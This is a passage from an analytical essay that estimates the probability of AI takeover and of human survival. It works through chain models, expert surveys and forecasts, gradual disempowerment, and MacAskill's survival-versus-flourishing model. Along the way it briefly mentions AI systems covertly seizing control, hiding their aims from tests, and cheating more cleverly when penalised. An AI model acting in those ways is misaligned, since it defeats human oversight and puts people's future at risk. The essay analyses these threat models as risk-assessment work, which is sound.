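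The error comes from treating the steps as independent when they share a cause. Suppose someone thinks the pessimist and the strong optimist in the table are equally likely to be right. Their chance that all four layers fail should be the average of 65.61% and 0.01%, which is about 33%. If they instead average the two views on each layer, they get a 50% chance of failure per layer, and multiplying those gives only 6.25%.

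The two answers differ because the failure of one layer is evidence that the next will fail too. If the technical barriers fail, the pessimist is probably right, and the chance that a ban also fails rises from 50% to 82%. Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for this, but people may enter their overall estimate for each layer rather than one that assumes the earlier layers have failed.

Layers can also undermine each other, as when successful oversight makes a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

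Estimating risk from a list of ways to fail tends to give too high a number, the opposite of the bias in multiplying a chain of steps. If someone lists ten routes to disaster and gives each an independent 5% chance, the total is about 40%. Few people would assign a probability as low as 0.1% to a vivid scenario they have just described. The routes also often overlap. For example, "AI blackmails a government" and "AI takes over the power grid" might be two parts of the same takeover.

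The estimated risk falls as the list of ways to survive gets longer. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few survival stories that don't fit neatly into their four, such as a stable conflict in which misaligned AI systems keep each other from destroying humanity. Counting this as a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 3.1%.

The four factors C, M, O and W are a chain too, so someone who has no idea and gives each one 0.5 will also get 6.25%. It helps to guess the final probability directly as well. If the guess and the product are far apart, at least one is wrong, and looking for the reason usually reveals a step the person had not thought through.

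### Opinions without a model

Most other published figures are opinions with no calculation behind them. Katja Grace and colleagues collected one set in October 2023 by surveying 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute collected another in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions) spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other.

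The other estimates come from individuals. Christiano gave one set of figures in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"* and another in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* of September 2026. Hubinger gave his in a post on X, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Hinton gave his to the BBC, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Amodei gave his to Axios, which repeated it in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

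| Who and when | Event | Period | Stated conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | None | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | None | 0.38% (median) |
| Christiano, April 2023 | AI takeover | No end date | None | 22% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in any way | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI | 46% |
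| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date | None | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | No end date | None | 10% (median) |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | None | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10 years | None | Over 10% |
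| Hinton, September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Not given | None | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | All things considered | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Loss of control | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Not given | The fastest and easiest development possible | About 50% |

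None of these figures is for overt takeover alone. Christiano's come closest, because he estimates takeover or loss of control rather than extinction. His figures include hidden takeovers, so they can serve as upper limits. To estimate overt takeover from his 15%, readers have to guess what share would be overt. A guess of 40%, for example, would give 6%.

The extinction figures are less useful because overt takeover could be more or less likely than extinction. For example, if half of all takeovers ended in extinction and AI caused extinction in no other way, a 10% chance of extinction would imply a 20% chance of takeover.

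### Surveys and tournaments

In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or disempowerment, but 10% for this happening because people cannot control AI. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the more likely explanation for the higher median is that mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A difference between 5% and 10% in such a survey therefore means very little.

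The survey is better evidence of worry about AI beyond a few campaigners than of the size of the risk, because publishing machine learning papers doesn't give anyone practice at forecasting wars or political crises. Its respondents also answered before companies were selling agents that could work alone for hours.

The tournament is the best published support for a very low estimate. The superforecasters put AI extinction at about an eighth of the specialists' figure, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. But the organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, so a takeover that left a million people alive and permanently powerless would not have counted. The median estimates for a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were much higher, about 12% for the specialists and 2% for the superforecasters.

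The superforecasters' skill may not carry over to questions like these. They earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or so, and nobody has a record of forecasting unprecedented catastrophes decades ahead. Both groups also gave less than a 10% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This weakens any part of their optimism that rested on slow progress. It doesn't show that their extinction figures are too low, since faster progress makes C higher but is little evidence about M, O or W.

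### What Christiano's figures mean

Christiano has given several estimates that people often confuse. Fortune (2023) reported his warning about a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario". In a post from around the same time, he put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future at 46%, with 22 points from takeover and the other 24, a little over half, from other causes. He also put the chance that most people would die because of a takeover at 11%, half the chance of the takeover itself.

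His September 2026 figures, 4% in the first year and 15% over three, cover much shorter periods. They imply an average risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. If the risk then stayed at 6% a year, which he didn't predict, it would reach about 45% over ten years. His 15% over three years may therefore be more alarming than Hubinger's "over 10%" over ten.

In the same statement, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. His 4% must therefore mostly reflect uncertainty about whether such AI will arrive within a year and whether people will slow down or fix alignment first. He thought full automation of AI research could easily take from several months to several years. Someone who agrees with him about the danger but expects superintelligence in 2040 could reasonably give a one-year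 figure close to zero.

His one-year figures are easier to compare than his 15% in September and 50% in November, which rest on different conditions. In the podcast interview that Zvi quotes, he said the risk was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. In ratio terms, 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%, so his one-year estimate may not have changed much. But he had become more worried about the speed of progress, so some increase seems likely.

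His November figures also give a rough idea of how likely he thinks a loss of control is after C. He put C at one in three for the next year without a slowdown. If his figure of at least 10% for losing control in that year assumes the same path, and nearly all of that risk comes from AI that capable, then M, W and the choice of an open or hidden route together come to at least 0.3. The estimate is rough because he gave the two figures separately and never combined them.

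Christiano said in a lecture that he had no quantitative model or reference class for his estimate, and that somebody else might say 10%, 50% or 90%. Everyone else in the table also lacks a quantitative model and a reference class.

### Whose opinions these are

Several of the people who give high figures know each other and have read each other's work. Carlsmith thanks Christiano, Hubinger, Grace, Karnofsky, Soares and Yudkowsky for comments on early stages of his project, and says that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being concerned about them. Hinton's remark in September was a response to Hubinger's figure. Agreement among such people on something like 10% is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

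Some critics go further and suspect them of having other motives. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, published weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as either a blunder or fear marketing. Carlsmith, however, published his estimate years before the planned sale. Infobae cites a remark in Gizmodo that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Motives are a reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but they don't determine whether it is right.

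People who think the risk is negligible have rarely put a number on it. According to the Los Angeles Times, optimists say that people dealt with problems such as the Y2K bug as they emerged, and that even the strongest AI would need human help to build things in the physical world. These arguments are about recovery and W, and it would be useful to know whether the people making them put the chance of a lasting AI victory at 10% or one in a million. Without such figures, worried people will be overrepresented in published estimates, and the average estimate will be higher than the average among informed people.

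## What the answer does to the chance of survival

Even a perfect estimate of overt takeover would be only part of an estimate of survival, because humanity could lose control for good in other ways. Let T be the chance of an irrecoverable overt takeover, which is C × M × O × W. Let G be the chance of some other irrecoverable loss if no overt takeover happens. Then

survival = (1 − T) × (1 − G)

T and G have to cover the same period. The table covers the years to 2040 for three imaginary readers, and all the inputs are illustrative. The doubtful reader expects training to leave most systems with modest goals, and thinks the few that aim to take control would be hurried and weak. The worried reader expects even secret plans to end in open force, so this reader's O and W are both high.

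| Reader | C | M | O | W | T | G | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8% | 15% | 78% |
| Worried | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 40% | 30% | 42% |

The doubtful reader is almost sure there will be no overt takeover, but still sees about a 5% chance of a permanent loss, nearly all of it from G. On the middling reader's estimates, removing the risk of overt takeover would raise the chance of survival from 78% to 85%, while removing every other risk would raise it to 92%. Removing the risk of overt takeover would help more only on the worried reader's estimates, raising the chance of survival to 70%, compared with 60% for removing every other risk.

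### What easy prevention would add

Suppose someone puts T at 20% and G at 15%, which makes the chance of survival 0.8 × 0.85, or 68%. If they then become convinced that companies and governments will take modest measures that cut T to 2%, the chance of survival rises to 0.98 × 0.85, or about 83%.

Fifteen points is a big improvement, so the claim that takeover is easy to avert matters a lot if true. But cutting T from 2% to zero would add less than two more points. With G at 15%, no amount of progress against overt takeover can raise survival above 85%.

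The gain is also smaller when G is larger. If G is 50%, the same cut in T would raise survival only from 40% to 49%. Anyone who argues that humanity will probably survive because overt takeover is easy to prevent therefore also needs to argue that G is low.

### Other ways to lose control for good

For example, G is about 15% if covert takeover has a 5% chance, gradual disempowerment 8%, and a permanent seizure of power by people using AI 3%, each assuming that the ones before it don't happen. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.97, or about 85%. A fuller estimate would add causes that have little to do with AI, such as an engineered pandemic.

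The figure for covert takeover must be consistent with the four factors. For the middling reader, C × M is 0.4, and in half of those cases no system makes an open attempt, which leaves 0.2. If AI systems secretly gained control in a quarter of these remaining cases, that would account for the 5%.

People could also use AI to take power for themselves. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states depend on people who might refuse an order. If AI did those jobs, a small group that controlled the AI could seize a country without many people's obedience. According to Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), very few people work on preventing AI-enabled military coups. Rule by such a group counts as a loss here if nearly everyone else permanently loses any say, though some readers may count it as survival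 because humans would still be in charge.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone doing anything hostile. Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments can't run without people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies pay workers, who spend the money on things they want, so companies make those things. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat people. Voting and boycotts also give people some influence. It is easy to overlook how much economies and governments depend on people, because nobody has seen a society where they don't.

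AI that did nearly every job better and more cheaply would end this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to oil-funded states, which tend to listen less to their citizens because they need less from them. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept them in charge might fall behind its rivals. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so success at alignment would lower M but might do little to prevent it.

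David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares people in such an economy to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new wealth went to others. In an interview with Wiblin in August 2025, Duvenaud said that people might live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. He thinks the more frightening stage would come later, when people and machines had to compete for scarce resources such as land or energy.

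Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. If this covers every route to a permanent loss, and T is 20%, a 75% chance of doom implies a G of about 69%. Cutting T to 2% would then raise the chance of survival only from 25% to about 31%. Kulveit and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result.

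These figures are very high for an argument with a gap that Duvenaud acknowledges. He has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever, and a small share of an enormous economy could be plenty to live on. But people could be rich and still have no influence, so the gap is a better reason to doubt poverty or extinction than to doubt disempowerment.

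### Whether people would notice and turn back

A slow loss gives people time to notice it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society moving towards disaster, with each change reinforcing the next and little serious opposition. He thinks this is unrealistic, because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and force changes of policy. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who describes technology as opening a door that people must still decide to walk through.

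Handing decisions to AI is also not permanent in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The handover becomes permanent only once all three are gone.

People could measure the trend before then. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one AI makes. If officials overrode 20% of recommendations one year and 2% a few years later, that would be a warning, although it could also mean that the recommendations had improved.

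Boudreaux is less confident about what he calls agenda control, in which AI chooses the options that people see. A minister might pick freely from three plans and never learn that there was a fourth. Measuring overrides would not reveal this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where people might not detect small losses of control until they had ceded authority.

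Noticing the trend also isn't enough to stop it. Humanity has no central authority that could decide to reverse course, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out, and each decision to delegate may be sensible for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing the revenue that AI generates, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and limiting what AI can own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because people will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. But they believe people can still intervene.

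The main disagreement is about how long people would keep the power to resist. Strikes work while employers need workers, and revolts work while governments need human soldiers. Suppose people have a 15% chance each year of reversing the trend while they have that power. Over ten years, their chance of success is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If fast progress leaves them only three years, it is about 39%.

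Jedlička's objection seems strong enough to reject the idea that gradual disempowerment is the default outcome and that nothing can interrupt it. But it is a much weaker reason for calm, because he expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. A society in the middle of such a conflict might also make worse decisions about takeover.

### When one danger replaces another

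The rise in survival from 68% to 83% depends on G staying at 15% while T falls, but G might not stay there. Well-guarded data centres and rehearsed shutdowns can make an open attempt hopeless without changing a system's goals. Some systems might turn to covert means instead, much as, according to Wiblin, models penalised for cheating sometimes cheat more cleverly.

If blocking open takeover raised G from 15% to 24%, the chance of survival would be 0.98 × 0.76, or about 74%. That is still higher than the 68% without the measures, but the rise in G would cancel more than half of the gain. If G reached about 31%, the measures would no longer improve the chance of survival.

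Out of 100 possible futures, the measures prevent an overt takeover in 18, and another 80 would have avoided one anyway. If those 80 keep their 15% risk of some other permanent loss, a G of 24% means that 11 or 12 of the 18 end in such a loss. This is a high rate of substitution. If few systems would switch to covert means, the increase in G should be smaller.

But G could be higher in those 18 futures even if no AI changed its plans. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, or badly run, with a 38% risk. If people learn that a catastrophe would have happened without their intervention, the chance that they live in the badly run world rises from 50% to 95%, because 38 of every 40 such catastrophes happen there. A world that came so close to a takeover probably also has weak defences against covert takeover and coups.

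Some measures would cause much more substitution than others. Training that leaves a system with no tendency to seek control makes both covert and overt takeover less likely. Putting all advanced AI in a single guarded government project might make it harder for AI to break out, but easier for whoever ran the project to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem with protecting people's incomes. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI, people depend on the government instead of the job market, and the government no longer needs their taxes. Sienicki and Sienicki are right that blocking one route shows only that this route is safer, and that people have to check the others before saying anything about the total risk.

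### Why "probably easy" can still mean a high risk

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that prevention is easy, in which case T will be 1%. They give a 20% chance to its being hard, in which case T will be 60%. Their overall T is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%

This person can say that takeover is probably easy to avert, but their overall estimate of the risk should be almost 13%, even though they consider 1% most likely. If G is 15% in both cases, the chance of survival is about 74%.

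The hard case contributes 12 of the 12.8 percentage points, so more evidence that the easy case is very easy makes little difference. Cutting the easy-case figure from 1% to 0.1% lowers the overall figure only to 12.1%. To get the overall figure below 2%, this person would have to be more than 98% sure that prevention is easy. Few of the arguments about alignment or shutdown could justify that much confidence, since they mostly concern systems that don't exist yet.

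Someone who can't choose between the three imaginary readers is in the same position. If each is equally likely to be right, T is the average of 0.2%, 8% and 40%, or about 16%, which is twice the middle reader's 8%.

Finding out early how hard prevention is would be very useful. Suppose tests could identify the hard case in time, and people responded with a slowdown that cut T from 60% to 20%. The average would fall from 12.8% to 4.8%, and nobody would have to slow down if prevention turned out to be easy. This example is optimistic, because the tests would have to work on systems that might be hiding their aims.

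### How confidence can undo prevention

People's beliefs about a danger can make it larger or smaller. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank whose customers think it is about to fail. They all withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. Believing that an AI takeover won't happen could instead make one more likely, because people who believe they are safe may stop doing what would have kept them safe.

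Suppose T is 20% without a set of precautions and 2% with them. If people think the risk is 20%, there is a 90% chance that they adopt the precautions, so the true risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If they think the risk is only 2%, there is a 50% chance that they adopt them, and the true risk is 11%. A forecaster who publishes an estimate of 2% on the assumption that everyone will take precautions therefore makes the estimate wrong, because people who believe it are less likely to take them.

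A forecast can allow for this. If the chance of adoption rises steadily from 50% to 90% as people's estimate of the risk rises from 2% to 20%, the only forecast that would stay accurate once people believed it is about 8.4%. People don't respond this neatly, but it follows that "the risk is low because we will deal with it" is hard to keep true once everybody believes it.

Like complacency, despair could lower the chance of survival, because people who think nothing will help have no reason to act. Jay Chooi, whose company tracks what robots can do, says in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that many people feel very powerless about gradual disempowerment.

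People may become less complacent as the danger grows. Forethought notes that the US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. On that basis, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to take 0.1 percentage points off the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. Forethought doesn't expect them to spend that much, but expects some of this demand for safety to appear as the evidence of danger gets stronger.

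The pauses of 2026 fit this prediction. The same mechanism would do much less to prevent covert takeover or gradual disempowerment, which may produce no clear evidence until late. Public pressure could therefore lower T but leave G almost unchanged.

### MacAskill's model

Some people look at estimates like these and conclude that survival is already likely enough for other problems to matter as much. The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the value of the future as a product:

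value = S × F

S, or Surviving, is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future almost worthless. F, or Flourishing, is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best that people could realistically achieve. In his main example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value of the future is 8% of that best. He says his own views are close to this, with S above 80% and F below 10%.

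With these numbers, removing every threat to survival would raise the value from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain. MacAskill concludes that work on improving the future deserves roughly the same priority as work on surviving. He doesn't claim it deserves more, because he thinks flourishing may be harder to influence.

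MacAskill's S is broader than survival in the sense of (1 − T)(1 − G). He lists the concentration of power as a problem of flourishing, so a permanent dictatorship could count as surviving. Forethought's formal version of the model is broader still. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other species would leave some chance of "survival", because another intelligent species might evolve. Someone could therefore agree with MacAskill's 80% and still think it much less likely that humans will keep control of their future.

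The most direct reply to MacAskill's argument is that survival is much less likely than it assumes. Christiano's warnings about takeover support this reply, and the worried reader put the chance of survival at 42%. But a lower chance of survival weakens the argument less than one might expect. The potential gain from flourishing is larger than the gain from surviving whenever S is greater than F. If F is 10%, it is about 6.5 times as large with an S of 42%, and 3 times as large with an S of 25%, which Duvenaud's estimate suggests.

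However, those ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. If flourishing is 10 times harder to influence than survival, a ratio of 36 still favours working on flourishing, but a ratio of 3 does so only if far fewer people are already working on it. Forethought's rough guess is that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected.

MacAskill's model also affects how much good it does to prevent a takeover. In Forethought's example of the two worlds, F is 19% in the well-run world and 1% in the badly run one, for an average of 10%. But a world that needed saving is 95% likely to be the badly run one, so its expected F is only 1.9%. Preventing a catastrophe there would do about a fifth as much good as the average suggests. Survival looks less valuable for this reason only to someone who measures the future against the best possible one. People who mainly want themselves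 and their children to live, and to keep some say in what happens to them, have no reason to value survival less.
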